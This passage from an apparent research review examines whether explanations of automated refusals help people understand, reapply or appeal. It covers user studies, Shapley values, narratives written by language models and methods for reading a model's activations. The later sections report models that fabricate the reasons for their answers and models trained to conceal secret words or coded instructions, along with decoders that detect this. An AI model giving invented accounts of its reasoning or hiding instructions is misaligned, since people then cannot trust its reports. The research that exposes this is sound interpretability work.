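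Eight of the ten people given empty explanations agreed that they understood how the app processed the data, compared with six of those given real explanations and two of those given none. Trust ratings were similar for real and empty explanations, and mostly higher than for no explanation. The app recommended a salad for lunch, although the instructions said the mother disliked salad. Four people in each of the two groups given explanations chose the salad, and nobody in the group without explanations did.

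Eiband and colleagues had ten people per group and described these results without testing them statistically. The empty explanations also contained some information. In one, participants read that the recommended meal would give the best result "since it was calculated by the algorithm". This is a poor reason, but it came with a claim that the salad was better than the alternatives, which the group without explanations didn't see.

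*Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) describes a larger experiment that also tested what people had learned. In it, 189 Americans recruited online had to choose the age at which people should start claiming Social Security, the US state pension, to get the most money over their lives. Everyone practised on ten cases and saw the best answer after each. One group also got informative explanations, a second got empty ones and a third got none. All three groups then did ten new cases without help.

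People who had read informative explanations made smaller errors than those who had read empty ones, and earned larger bonuses for accuracy than those who had read empty explanations or none. Empty explanations were no better than none, yet participants found them as satisfying as the informative ones. A company that tested its refusal letters by asking customers how satisfied they were could therefore send letters that taught customers nothing.

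The explanations in this experiment taught people the rules of a pension system, and none of the participants had been refused anything. Langer and her colleagues thought that people examine a reason more closely when they have more cause to, so an empty reason might not satisfy someone who has just been refused a loan. Neither the diet app nor the pension task could test this.

Other follow-ups have produced mixed results. Shymanski and colleagues describe an experiment by Bingjie Liu in which empty explanations increased trust when people thought a human gave them, but not when they thought a machine did. In *Explaining the Unexplainable* (2024), 162 people used an unreliable system whose answers were hard to verify. Those who saw potentially misleading explanations trusted it significantly more than those who saw only its predictions.

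But Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, found the opposite when people had to guess whether a song had won or lost at the Eurovision Song Contest. Fewer people followed the AI when it came with bogus explanations, which were plausible but not very faithful to how the AI decided, than when it came with none. Bad explanations may have put them off because people have their own opinions about songs, and most participants leaned towards their own intuitive choices. An applicant refused credit knows her own payments but probably not how credit scoring works, so she might reject a false statement about her payments and accept a false one about the scoring.

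### Explanations written by language models

A language model can turn a table of feature attributions into fluent prose, and readers seem to like the result. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), people rated their understanding and trust significantly higher when charts explaining an AI's decisions came with text by a language model. Those whose ratings of their own understanding rose most also tended to gain the most trust. But the experiments with empty explanations show that such ratings can rise even when people have learned nothing.

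Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, tested whether short narratives written by GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 helped readers with five tasks about a system that forecasts a household's weekly electricity use. In one task, readers estimated the size of the forecast's error by choosing one of four ranges. They were right 41.7% of the time with the feature attributions and the system's accuracy figures, and 39.2% when they also had a narrative. The narratives didn't improve accuracy on the other four tasks either. When the system was working on unusual data, the narratives seemed to make readers less likely to notice that its forecasts were unreliable.

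In these experiments, however, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 also did the judging, as stand-ins for human laypeople. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that narratives inflate confidence regardless of their content, because mismatched ones had the same effect. The evidence is uneven even for these models, since adding a narrative to the full set of figures did not significantly raise confidence in the error-band task. The experiments are a good reason to test people on such text as well as ask whether they like it, but they don't show how people would do.

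### Explanations that address a likely mistake

The strongest favourable result comes from a study of explanations worded by GPT-4. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) asked 628 American adults to choose the best of seven kinds of exercise for fictional people, such as Natalie, a retired 62-year-old who wants to build muscle and become more flexible.

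An ordinary explanation in this experiment listed everything in favour of the AI's choice, pilates. A *contrastive* explanation began with the choice most people would make, resistance training, and gave the reason pilates was better, which was that both build muscle but pilates also improves flexibility. To generate contrastive explanations, the researchers trained a separate model on laypeople's choices to predict the likely mistake. There was little room for GPT-4 to invent anything, because the predictive models had already set the two exercises and how they differed.

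Participants did five cases alone, then 14 with whatever help their group received, then five more alone. The table gives their accuracy on the last five, adjusted for how well they did on the first five.

| Help with the middle 14 cases | Later accuracy without help |
|---|---|
| Contrast with the predicted mistake | 47% |
| Contrast with the participant's own choice | 43% |
| Contrast with a random alternative | 41% |
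| Ordinary explanation | 39% |
| No AI | 32% |

Contrasting the AI's choice with the predicted mistake worked significantly better than an ordinary explanation, by 8 percentage points. That is less than half a question out of five, but participants had practised on only 14 cases. All three contrastive groups also did significantly better than the group without AI, but the group given ordinary explanations did not. These comparisons with the group without AI are less reliable, because the researchers removed people who scored below 20% or kept choosing the same exercise, but only from the groups with AI. This doesn't affect the comparison between contrastive and ordinary explanations.

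People's feelings of competence did not correlate with how much they had learned. Contrastive explanations also did not protect them from the AI's mistakes. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, people with AI help chose correctly 14% of the time, compared with 29% for people working alone on the same cases.

Buçinca and colleagues studied people who use AI advice, so their results don't transfer directly to people whom a system has judged. Their participants were learning to make a kind of decision themselves, and the explanations helped by teaching them facts about exercise. A refused loan applicant needs to know what the lender held against her and whether it was true, rather than how to grant loans well. The experiment didn't measure whether explanations help with this.

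The method might still be useful to her. If most refused applicants assume that their income was too low, a letter could say that the main problem was a recorded missed payment, not income. The lender would first have to find out what its applicants tend to assume.

### Who took part and what was at stake

Most participants in these experiments were online volunteers, and many were well educated. All but three of the 236 workers in Röber and colleagues' study had a degree, and Kölmel and colleagues recruited only students of technical subjects. Researchers also removed people who failed checks. Kölmel and colleagues excluded six students who got basic questions about the explanations or the software wrong, even after a tutorial. These choices are sensible ways to get clean data, but refused applicants include people who would fail such checks. In the consent research, people with less education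 were also less likely to understand the unfamiliar ideas, so the scores may be higher than a lender's real customers would achieve.

However, the volunteers had little at stake. VanNostrand and colleagues paid up to $2 extra for correct answers, and Röber and colleagues offered a chance to win a £50 gift card. Someone who has lost a mortgage has far more reason to read the letter carefully, and she can take it to a friend or an adviser. But she may also be too upset or too busy to study it, so it is hard to say whether she would understand it better or worse than a volunteer.

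The models were much simpler than most commercial ones. Chromik and colleagues' loan model had seven inputs and VanNostrand and colleagues' had four, yet people still made many mistakes. A system with hundreds of interacting inputs would presumably be harder to predict, although an explanation of one refusal could still be short.

Researchers also tested people only during the session, sometimes with the explanation still on the screen. An applicant can reread her letter, so the lack of later tests is mainly a problem for recourse, where she may have to act on the explanation for a year before reapplying, and for Buçinca and colleagues' finding, since they didn't test whether the new skill lasted.

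Because the cases were invented, the experiments also couldn't test whether participants who played refused applicants would notice that the lender had the facts wrong, which matters most for contesting a decision. These participants could show that they understood the explanation, but they had no records of their own income or loan to compare it with.

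## Experiments on whether people reapply or appeal more successfully

A refused applicant can use an explanation to improve her next application or to argue that the refusal was wrong. Researchers can test whether explanations help people succeed at either, but they rarely have. Computer scientists have proposed more than 350 methods for generating counterfactuals, many for recourse. *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach* (Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos, 2025) cites a survey of over 100 such methods, only 21% of which had been tested with users.

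### Planning a second application

Upadhyay and colleagues ran three experiments in which online workers played career counsellors advising students whom an employer had rejected for an internship. Each student's CV showed four skills, rated from 0 to 5 stars. The counsellor saw an explanation of the rejection, presented as feedback from the hiring manager, and then chose up to four courses from a timetable for the next three semesters. Each course added one star to a skill.

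The new application had to succeed and be ready quickly, because the students were struggling to pay rent and might have to drop out. Participants earned a 5-cent bonus for a successful plan that took two semesters, 1 cent for one that took three, and nothing for a plan that failed.

The system that produced the explanations had no information about the timetable. In *aligned* tasks, a counsellor who followed the explanation could get the student ready in two semesters. In *misaligned* tasks, following it took three semesters, although a two-semester plan existed.

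The employer's model gave the four skills weights of 0.8, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 per star. Suppose these skills are calculus, statistics, algebra and geometry, and a student is 2.1 points short. One counterfactual explanation is that two more stars in calculus and one in statistics would have been enough, since 1.6 + 0.5 = 2.1. If calculus is offered only in the second and third semesters, once in each, this plan takes three semesters. She could also gain 2.1 points in two semesters with one course in calculus, two in statistics and one in algebra (0.8 + 1.0 + 0.3), but the counterfactual doesn't show this option. A ranked list of calculus, statistics and algebra doesn't show how many stars she needs, but it could help her choose courses while she can't take calculus.

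In each experiment, participants did some tasks with reason codes and others with another type of explanation. The table gives the result for the other explanation first, then the result for reason codes. The semester figures are averages for successful applications only.

| Rival to reason codes | Participants | Applications that succeeded | Semesters, aligned | Semesters, misaligned | Preferred the rival |
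|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One counterfactual | 100 | 78.5% v 77.2% | 2.00 v 2.08 | 2.90 v 2.47 | 74% |
| Feature attributions | 100 | 81.0% v 79.2% | 2.09 v 2.06 | 2.62 v 2.52 | 76% |
| Two counterfactuals | 102 | 88.1% v 72.3% | 2.00 v 2.01 | 2.95 v 2.36 | 75% |

A single counterfactual did not significantly raise the success rate, and it delayed students when it clashed with the timetable. In that case, successful plans took an average of 2.90 semesters. Since every successful plan took either two or three semesters, about 90% took three, compared with about 47% for reason codes. Most people took the courses that the counterfactual named. When it fitted the timetable, it saved only 0.08 of a semester on average.

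Feature attributions, shown as a bar chart, gave people more information than reason codes but led to slightly slower plans in misaligned tasks. The long bar for the top skill may have led people to wait for that skill. One participant took two astronomy courses because astronomy was "almost double the importance of the others".

Two counterfactuals raised the success rate by 16 percentage points over reason codes. When only one counterfactual fitted the timetable, people mostly chose it, and their plans took 2.13 semesters, compared with 2.34 for reason codes. When neither fitted, people mostly followed one anyway. If success rates in those tasks were close to the overall rates, then about 46% of applications planned with reason codes succeeded within two semesters, 26% in three, and 28% failed. With two counterfactuals, about 4% succeeded within two semesters, 84% in three, and 12% failed.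 Reason codes would therefore suit a student facing eviction, while two counterfactuals would suit someone who can wait but needs to avoid another refusal.

Participants liked reason codes least in all three experiments. People who preferred counterfactuals praised their exact numbers.

The experiment didn't measure how often a counterfactual clashes with a real applicant's circumstances, because the researchers built the clash into the timetable. Upadhyay and colleagues think misaligned tasks are more realistic, since no algorithm can know everything that matters in a person's life, which is plausible, but they didn't test it. Their reason codes were also more useful for planning than an American lender's would be. The codes ranked skills by the model's weights, so counsellors could see roughly how much each course was worth, while a lender lists what counted most against one applicant.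 Participants also practised with both kinds of explanation and saw whether their plans worked, which a refused applicant can't do.

### Counting the right appeals

All participants in those experiments had to treat the refusal as correct. When people contest decisions, it is less obvious which outcome to measure, and Huang and Grote say that few scholars have specified what it means for an explanation to enable people to contest a decision.

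A good refusal letter should lead more people who were wrongly refused to appeal, and fewer who were rightly refused, so more appeals are not necessarily better. One American interviewee in *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020) said, "You need the explanation to make the appeal", but interviewees also pointed out that an explanation might show there was no reason to appeal. According to the policy submissions in *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021), people likewise need an explanation to judge whether to contest a decision.

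Suppose a lender wrongly refuses 100 people and rightly refuses 900, and that appeals succeed only when the refusal was wrong. After a vague letter, 30% of each group appeal. After a specific letter, 60% of the wrongly refused and 10% of the rightly refused appeal. After a soothing letter, 15% of each group appeal.

| | Vague letter | Specific letter | Soothing letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeals by the wrongly refused (errors caught) | 30 | 60 | 15 |
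| Appeals by the rightly refused | 270 | 90 | 135 |
| All appeals | 300 | 150 | 150 |
| Share of appeals that succeed | 10% | 40% | 10% |
| Gap between the two groups' appeal rates | 0 points | 50 points | 0 points |

Compared with the vague letter, the specific letter halves the number of appeals and doubles the number of errors caught. Counting appeals would therefore make the vague letter look best at helping people challenge decisions. Treating fewer appeals as a sign of a better explanation would make the specific and soothing letters look equally good, although the soothing one leaves 85 errors uncaught and the specific one leaves 40.

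The share of appeals that succeed can also mislead. If only ten people appealed and all ten were right, every appeal would succeed, but 90 errors would remain. The gap between the two groups' appeal rates avoids these mistakes because it shows whether the letter helped people tell a wrong decision from a right one. Researchers should still report both rates. If a letter led 90% of the wrongly refused and 40% of the rightly refused to appeal, the gap would also be 50 points, but the lender would have to review 450 appeals to catch 90 errors.

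A lender can't calculate the gap from its own records because it doesn't know which unappealed refusals were wrong. An experimenter could calculate it by planting errors in some participants' files, randomly assigning the letters, and counting who appeals. No such experiment appears to have been published, though a limited search could have missed one.

Even a letter that gives specific reasons helps correct errors only if the appeal process works. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) argues that researchers and regulators have focused on telling people why a decision was made, and have paid much less attention to whether people can get evidence, reach someone who will decide the appeal, and obtain a remedy.

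### A refusal that depended on sex

In the closest experiment, participants were asked whether they wanted to contest a refusal but had no way to do so. In *Some Critical and Ethical Perspectives on the Empirical Turn of AI Interpretability*, John-Mathews (2021) asked 800 members of a consumer panel to imagine that a bank's AI had refused them a loan of 1,500 euros. For half of them, the model used the applicant's sex. The researcher based this case on a woman in a real credit dataset whom the model refused but would have accepted as a man. For the other half, it did not use sex. Each half was divided into four groups of 100, which received either no explanation, a table of points, a chart of feature attributions, or two counterfactuals.

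| Explanation | Wished to contest, model used sex | Wished to contest, model did not use sex |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | Not reported |
| Points table | 55% | 39% |
| Feature attributions | 66% | 43% |
| Counterfactuals | 37% | 20% |

In all three pairs, more people wanted to contest the discriminatory refusal. John-Mathews reports that none of these gaps was statistically significant, which is puzzling because gaps this large between groups of 100 normally would be. The paper also doesn't explain how answers on a five-point scale became percentages.

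There is also little evidence that the explanations caused the gaps. The counterfactuals mentioned only the loan's size and length and were identical in both versions. The 17-point gap between those two groups must therefore have come from chance or from the introduction, which listed "Female" among the applicant's details only when the model used sex. The gaps for the points table (16 points) and the feature attributions (23 points) were similar, so those explanations may have added little.

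The points table was a poor test. It gave women only two points fewer than men, and participants read that they had scored 201 but needed more than 210, so the two extra points for being a man would not have been enough. In the version printed in the paper's appendix, the applicant's points add up to 243, which should have got her the loan.

The counterfactuals seemed to make people less critical. Among those refused by the model that took sex into account, 38% of people given counterfactuals wrote a negative comment about the decision, compared with 55% of those given no explanation, a significant difference. Fewer also wanted to contest the decision (37% compared with 58%), but this difference was not significant. Yet one of the counterfactuals was absurd. People who were refused 1,500 euros read that the bank would have approved a loan of between 3,000 and 4,000. Selbst and Barocas expected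 people's intuitions to alert them to oddities like this, but here people given the counterfactual were apparently less critical than those given no explanation.

The wish to contest also varied with education. Among people with a higher education, 78% wished to contest the discriminatory refusal and 47% the other refusal, a significant difference. Among those without, 36% and 32% did. These results exclude the counterfactuals. John-Mathews noticed that less educated participants more often criticised the use of an algorithm in general, for instance by saying that a bank should be more humane, while better educated participants tended to use details from the explanation. If real applicants do the same, an explanation will do much more to help better educated applicants make an argument that a bank has to answer.

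### Asking more of people who appeal

A field experiment on the discussion site Reddit counted real appeals, although it varied the appeal form and not the explanation. For *AppealMod* (2023), Atreja, Im and colleagues worked with the volunteer moderators of r/pics, a community of over 29 million users. Over four months in 2022, 880 people appealed after moderators banned them. 
In 438 cases, the appeal went straight to the moderators. The other 442 people first had to fill in a form that asked them to state the rule they had broken in their own words, describe what they had done and say what they would do differently.

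Only 131 of the 442 completed the form, though those who did typically took less than five minutes. Moderators granted 42 appeals from this group and 48 from the group without the form, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They had 70% fewer appeals to read from the group with the form, and granted 32% of them, compared with 11% from the other group. The specific letter had a similar effect on the lender's workload, though here the number of successful appeals did not rise.

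Atreja and colleagues also used 6,543 older appeals to train a model that predicted from a person's first message whether moderators would grant the appeal. People with better prospects were more likely to finish the form, which suggests that it mainly put off people with weak cases, though it may also have put off some who deserved to succeed. With only 90 successful appeals in total, the experiment could easily have failed to detect the loss of a quarter of them. Moderators also read the answers on the form, which may have persuaded them to grant some appeals they would otherwise have rejected, and this would hide such a loss.

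Moderators often lifted a ban because the person understood the rules and promised to follow them, so a granted appeal doesn't mean the ban was wrong. A lender's form would instead have to ask about mistakes in the applicant's file, and an extra form might discourage the applicants who find writing hardest.

In the pilot study, 11 of the 34 people who completed the form said they didn't know why the moderators had banned them, although the message announcing the ban had given the reason. The researchers then changed the form so that people had to copy the reason from that message before answering anything else. An appeal form for refused applicants could require this too, so that they would at least reread the reasons before deciding what to argue.

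### Explanations that make a decision seem fair

A serious objection to explanation rights is that an explanation may soothe people who were wrongly refused into giving up. There is some evidence that explanations make decisions seem fairer.

Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, showed 267 people a fictional loan process. They varied whether it included explanations, human oversight and a right to appeal, and whether the loan was for a holiday or a home. Explanations raised ratings of how fairly the process informed applicants, and the right to appeal raised ratings of how fair the procedure was. People who gave higher ratings on either measure also tended to rate the process as fairer overall. The researchers found no evidence that human oversight made a difference. Even with a right to appeal, participants could still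 give low ratings to their say in the process and their influence over the outcome.

Participants rated a process, and none had to decide whether to appeal a wrong refusal. So the experiment shows that explanations can make a process seem fairer, but not that they reduce justified appeals. John-Mathews' study is more relevant to the objection, because its counterfactual explanations reduced criticism of a discriminatory decision.

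Other results conflict with these. In John-Mathews' experiment, feature attributions did not lower the wish to contest a discriminatory refusal (66% with them, 58% with no explanation). Yurrita and colleagues describe a study by Schöffer and colleagues in which explanations led people to rate the information they received more highly but also to question the procedure. *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (2018) randomly assigned 325 people to one of four styles of explanation or to no explanation. According to Yurrita and colleagues, differences between the cases obscured any effect of style when each person saw only one style.

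The danger therefore seems to depend on what the explanation contains. John-Mathews' counterfactuals omitted sex, the one input that made the refusal discriminatory, and drew people's attention elsewhere. A company might choose such an explanation without meaning to hide anything. John-Mathews argues that companies that test explanations on customers and keep those that draw the fewest complaints will tend to select the ones least useful for exposing a wrong decision.

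Yurrita (2023), in *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision Making*, argues that researchers should study how explanations affect perceived fairness together with people's right to contest decisions. Yurrita also proposes that explanations cover why an organisation built and adopted a system and how the system reached a particular result. Knowing the organisation's reasons could give an applicant grounds to object to the system's use, but it wouldn't show her whether her file was wrong.

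### Help with contesting

Interviews can suggest what people need to make a justified appeal, but they can't show whether an explanation increases the number of such appeals. *Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems* (Yurrita Semperena, 2025), a dissertation, includes interviews about a system for detecting illegal holiday rentals. It found that contesting a decision was cooperative work, and that people's ability to do it depended on their dealings with officials and third parties, who could help them make sense of the decision. An experiment in which each participant reads a letter alone leaves out this help.

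Timothée Schmude's research in Vienna also supports the use of conversation. *Explainability and Contestability for the Responsible Use of Public Sector AI* (Schmude, 2025) describes how 30 people received explanations of an algorithm designed to predict job-seekers' chances of finding work. The explanations came with further written comments, a conversation or interactive controls. Participants welcomed the conversation, while some of those given written comments forgot what they had read or couldn't apply it.

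In a later study, *Information That Matters* (2024), 24 people without technical knowledge had 30 minutes to ask questions before a simulated public vote on whether to adopt a system. Half discussed the employment algorithm and half a health wristband. They asked why anyone wanted to use the system and how it would affect personal relationships, questions that existing methods of explanation don't cover. Before asking anything, only 4 of the 24 said they did not understand the system well, so helping only those who said they were confused would have helped very few people.

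Schmude has since run interviews and workshops with 43 people on how to design explanations for individuals and groups, and interviewed 14 experts in AI regulation about how explaining decisions relates to contesting them. A planned digital interface would adapt explanations to different users. Schmude warns that giving people ways to contest decisions can overwhelm the institutions that must respond. An interface that encouraged everyone to appeal, whatever their case, could therefore make people who were wrongly refused wait longer for a review.

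## How plain-language summaries of a model's decision are produced

A company that turns down thousands of people can't have someone write each explanation, so software has to do it. If a scoring model made the decision, software can calculate how much each input contributed, and a language model can turn the numbers into prose. If a language model made the decision, the company can prompt it to explain the decision. Researchers are also building systems that translate a language model's internal calculations into sentences.

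### Dividing a score among its inputs

A popular way to calculate contributions is with *Shapley values*, which come from game theory. The software, usually a tool called SHAP, starts from the baseline applicant and switches the inputs one at a time to the refused applicant's values, recording how much the score changes at each step. If two inputs interact, the changes depend on the order, so an input's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders. In the formula that Lukassen and colleagues give, the value of input i in a model with n inputs is

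φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. For the invented lender, f(S) is the score when the inputs in S have the refused applicant's values and the rest have the baseline applicant's. The second bracket is therefore the change in score from switching input i, and the first is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

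Under the invented lender's rule, the order in which the software switches the factors doesn't change their contributions, so the Shapley values are the ones already given: −30 for the missed payment, −15 for the debt ratio and −10 for income. Suppose the lender takes a further 12 points from anyone who has both a missed payment and a debt ratio above 60 per cent. Whichever of the two the software switches second triggers the penalty. Each comes second in half of the orders, so each gets an extra −6. The contributions become −36, −21 and −10, which still add up to the full difference from the baseline. The even split is a convention, because nothing in the lender's rule makes the missed payment responsible for exactly half of the penalty.

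A model with 20 inputs has over a million possible sets of inputs. A fast method gives exact values for models made of decision trees, but for many other models the software has to estimate them. Both the estimate and the choice of baseline can introduce errors before the summary is written.

### Turning the numbers into a letter

A language model could write this from the original three contributions:

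> We refused your application because you scored 10 and we require 20. Compared with our average applicant, you lost 30 points for one missed payment, 15 for a debt ratio of 80 per cent and 10 for an income of 40,000.

Or it could write this:

> Your income of 40,000 makes regular repayments difficult, as your recent missed payment shows. Your manageable debt counted in your favour but could not make up for this.

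The second letter sounds more like a person explaining a decision, but most of it is wrong. It puts the smallest factor first and reverses the effect of her debts. The lender's rule also has no information about when she missed a payment or whether that was related to her income.

In *Explingo*, Zytek, Pido and colleagues (2024) built a system to write such narratives and catch the bad ones. To write a narrative, GPT-4o receives a sentence about what the model predicts and a list of each input's name, value and contribution to the prediction. In one example, a living area of 2,090 square feet added 16,382.07 to a predicted house price, which GPT-4o rounded to "about $16,400" in the narrative. GPT-4o then grades each narrative against the list. A company could set the system to withhold any narrative with a low grade and show a chart instead.

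When GPT-4o was told only to convert the numbers into a narrative, it got full marks for accuracy but was long-winded. When the researchers gave it five hand-written narratives to imitate, its average grade for conciseness rose from 0.85 to 3.67 out of 4, while accuracy fell from 4.00 to 3.11. Each narrative got either 0 or 4 for accuracy, so the grader accepted about 78% of them as accurate. Accuracy rose to 3.80 when the researchers instead used one hand-written example and three generated ones that had already passed the grader.

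Some of the low grades were the grader's mistakes. It agreed with human graders on 48 of 50 narratives and accepted one of the 16 inaccurate ones. It also failed every narrative in a set about suspicious PDF files, possibly because they used phrases such as "larger file size" and the grader had no information about how large such files usually are. The model that wrote the narratives didn't have that information either. A letter that calls an income "low" has the same problem unless the lender supplies a figure for comparison.

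### What readers made of the narratives

Unlike Zytek and colleagues, Martens, Hinns and colleagues (2023) tested their narratives on readers, in *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models*. They gave GPT-4 a table of Shapley values and asked for a plausible, fluent story of up to eight sentences, ending with a summary. Asking for plausibility carries a risk. In their own sample, about a man whom a model had refused a loan, GPT-4 wrote that he lived in his own house, although the table listed him as renting.

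In the main test, 68 people played bank employees and answered four questions using a story and four using a chart of the Shapley values.

| Question | Correct with story | Correct with chart |
|---|---|---|
| Which one-sentence summary explains the assessment? | 83.8% | 33.8% |
| How would changing two inputs affect the decision? | 64.7% | 48.5% |
| Which statement matches the explanation? | 67.6% | 61.7% |
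| Would you grant the loan? (correct if the model agreed) | 44.1% | 44.1% |

The first two differences were statistically significant. This is better evidence than the ratings in most studies of such text, and it conflicts with Lukassen and colleagues, who found no gain in accuracy but used language models instead of human readers. The 50-point gap probably overstates the benefit. Every story ended with a summary, which must have made it easier to pick the right summary from a list. The stories were also compared with a technical chart, which few lenders would send to a customer. A short list of reasons would have been a fairer comparison.

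A separate group of lay readers found the stories convincing in 93.2% of cases. Data scientists, who also saw the numbers, agreed in 77.8%, and five of them objected that the stories contained assumptions beyond the facts.

Martens and colleagues also tested stories that GPT-4 had written without any information about how the model worked. In one case, an image classifier had mistaken a lighthouse for a missile. GPT-4's story attributed the error to the lighthouse's long shape, but blurring a cloud in the picture had been enough to change the classification. Readers rated these stories at least as convincing as their own explanations 66.8% of the time, compared with 75.4% for stories based on the blurring test. A company could therefore give explanations without calculating what would change the model's decision, and most of its customers might not notice.

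Later work has tried to make the narratives easier to check. In *How good is my story?* (2024), a second language model extracts the claims from each narrative so that software can compare them with the table. *NEURON* (2026) reports that narratives for clinicians covered 94% of the total contribution and scored 0.79 on measures of how well an explanation makes sense, compared with 0.27 for raw Shapley values.

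At least one such system is in regular use. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes software that flags bank accounts possibly used to move criminal money. Analysts found charts of Shapley values slow to interpret, so the developers added narratives. An analyst now reads about a sudden spike in incoming money, compared with the account's usual level, instead of seeing a variable name and "+0.34". Analysts reported that this helped them decide more quickly whether to investigate. The narratives are intended for analysts, not for the account holders.

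### Asking a language model for its reasons

An employer might instead give a language model a CV and ask whether to interview the candidate. If the model rejects her, the employer can ask it why and put the answer in a letter. The employer could also have the model write out its reasoning before deciding, and summarise that reasoning.

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time by calculating which tokens are likely to follow the text so far. When it rejects a job applicant, it produces the word "reject" this way. If it is then asked why, it produces the answer the same way, from text that now includes the CV and the rejection. Some of its earlier calculations are still available and may influence the answer, but nothing in the process checks the answer against them. "She lacked relevant experience" is likely to follow a rejection, whether or not her experience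 affected the decision.

Reasoning that the model writes before it decides is more promising, because it becomes part of the model's input for the decision. But the model may leave out something that influenced it, such as the candidate's name, or might have reached the same decision whatever it had written. If a second model then summarises the reasoning for the letter, it can introduce new mistakes and cannot restore what the first model left out.

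A model can invent the reason it gives for an answer. In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, for large prime numbers that it had not memorised, such as the 9,950th. It answered correctly once they put the answer in the question and called it a "top-secret shortcut". When they asked whether it had used any shortcuts, it tended to make up a method, in one case "some clever math and a dash of computational magic". This explanation was false, though the model may have been following the hint that the shortcut was secret.

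The Court of Justice requires companies to explain the procedure and principles they actually applied. An employer that only passes on the model's answer has no evidence that it has met this requirement.

### What activations are

Researchers have therefore tried to read the calculations themselves. A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, which dozens of layers update in turn using information from earlier tokens. These intermediate numbers are called the model's *activations*. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has 4,096 activations per token between one layer and the next. The model's weights stay the same after training, but its activations change with each text it processes.

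The invented lender's rule also has intermediate results: 80 points for income, −30 for the missed payment and −40 for debt. Each comes from one named input, so anyone can tell what it means. Activations have no such labels, and a single fact about an applicant may be spread over thousands of numbers.

### Training a model to answer questions about activations

In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) trained a second language model, the decoder, to answer questions about the first one's activations. This training requires examples with known answers, so the researchers instructed the first model to behave in a certain way, for instance like a pirate, and recorded its activations. They then gave the decoder these activations with a question such as "What is the assistant's tone?" and trained it until its answers matched the instruction. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*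 (2026), a commercial language model wrote the instructions, questions and answers.

Training a decoder on known answers works for questions about what someone told the model. But nobody has known answers to "Why did you reject this candidate?", so a decoder has to go beyond what it learned in training to answer it.

The decoder may also simply reconstruct the text that the first model was reading. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes this usual objection, called *text inversion*. Given activations from a loan file, the decoder could infer that the file contained a missed payment and give a sensible reason for the refusal, without detecting anything about how the model had used that fact.

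Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained decoders on a more varied set of about a million examples, then tested them on information absent from the text. Some of the models they examined had learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The decoder, which they call an *activation oracle*, named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading a model's internals. When models were following coded instructions they had learned not to reveal, the decoder scored 59% and the best earlier method 52%.

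In another test, models had learned facts about 100 invented people, such as their favourite food. Oracles were given activations from a sentence containing only a person's name. The oracles for three open models got about 14% of the facts right, and one for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 got 35%. The open models answered over 80% correctly when asked directly. Reading activations is therefore most useful for information that a model won't or can't give when asked. Karvonen and colleagues also warn that their oracles often guess wrong and give an answer even when they have little basis for one.

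Huang and colleagues designed a decoder whose answers people can trace. An encoder first reduces each token's activations to the 16 strongest of 32,768 learned concepts, and the decoder receives only those. Software generates a description of each concept from the texts in which that concept is most active. The researchers trained the encoder and decoder together to predict the next words of web pages, then trained the decoder to answer questions about what a model had assumed about its user, such as whether the user was married.

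Huang and colleagues used this *predictive concept decoder* to examine refusals. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused 50 harmful requests, typically citing the user's safety. When the researchers asked the decoder whether the model was more concerned about the user or itself, it mentioned legal liability about half the time. In 48 of the 50 cases, the description of one of the most active concepts included legal contexts. But the wording of the researchers' question suggested self-interest as an answer, and the same description also covered full stops and references to future events. They acknowledge that it is hard to test directly why a model refused.

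The 16-concept limit made the decoder's answers traceable, but in the prime-number experiment, the decoder revealed the shortcut most often when the researchers removed that limit and gave it all the activations.

A rejected candidate might learn from a decoder like this that the model had inferred she was a woman, even if her CV didn't mention her sex. That would give her a reason to ask for an investigation, though it wouldn't show that the inference had affected the decision.

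### Training a model to predict its own behaviour

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) used experiments to obtain correct explanations to train models on. They gave Qwen3-8B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, multiple-choice questions with a line such as "Hint: B". Then they removed the hint and recorded whether and how the model's answer changed. They trained a copy of Qwen3-8B to predict these results, and did the same with a Llama model. In a harder task, the models had to predict what would happen if the researchers replaced some of Qwen's activations.

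| Model making the prediction | Effect of removing the hint | Effect of replacing activations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 83.4% | 64.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 8.9% | 5.0% |

The untrained model's 8.9% is oddly low. It nearly always predicted that removing the hint would change nothing, which should have been right about half the time, so it may often have got the rest of the answer wrong. The comparison between the two trained models is more informative, and Li and colleagues take it as evidence that a model can learn to explain itself better than another model can explain it.

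An employer could train its model to answer a similar question, such as whether it would have rejected the candidate without the two-year gap in her CV. But the employer could also delete the gap and run the model again, which is how Li and colleagues got their correct answers. For a single letter, rerunning the model would be simpler and more reliable than using an explainer that is wrong about one time in six. Li and colleagues say that in high-stakes cases, people must check such explanations with more rigorous methods.

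### Natural language autoencoders

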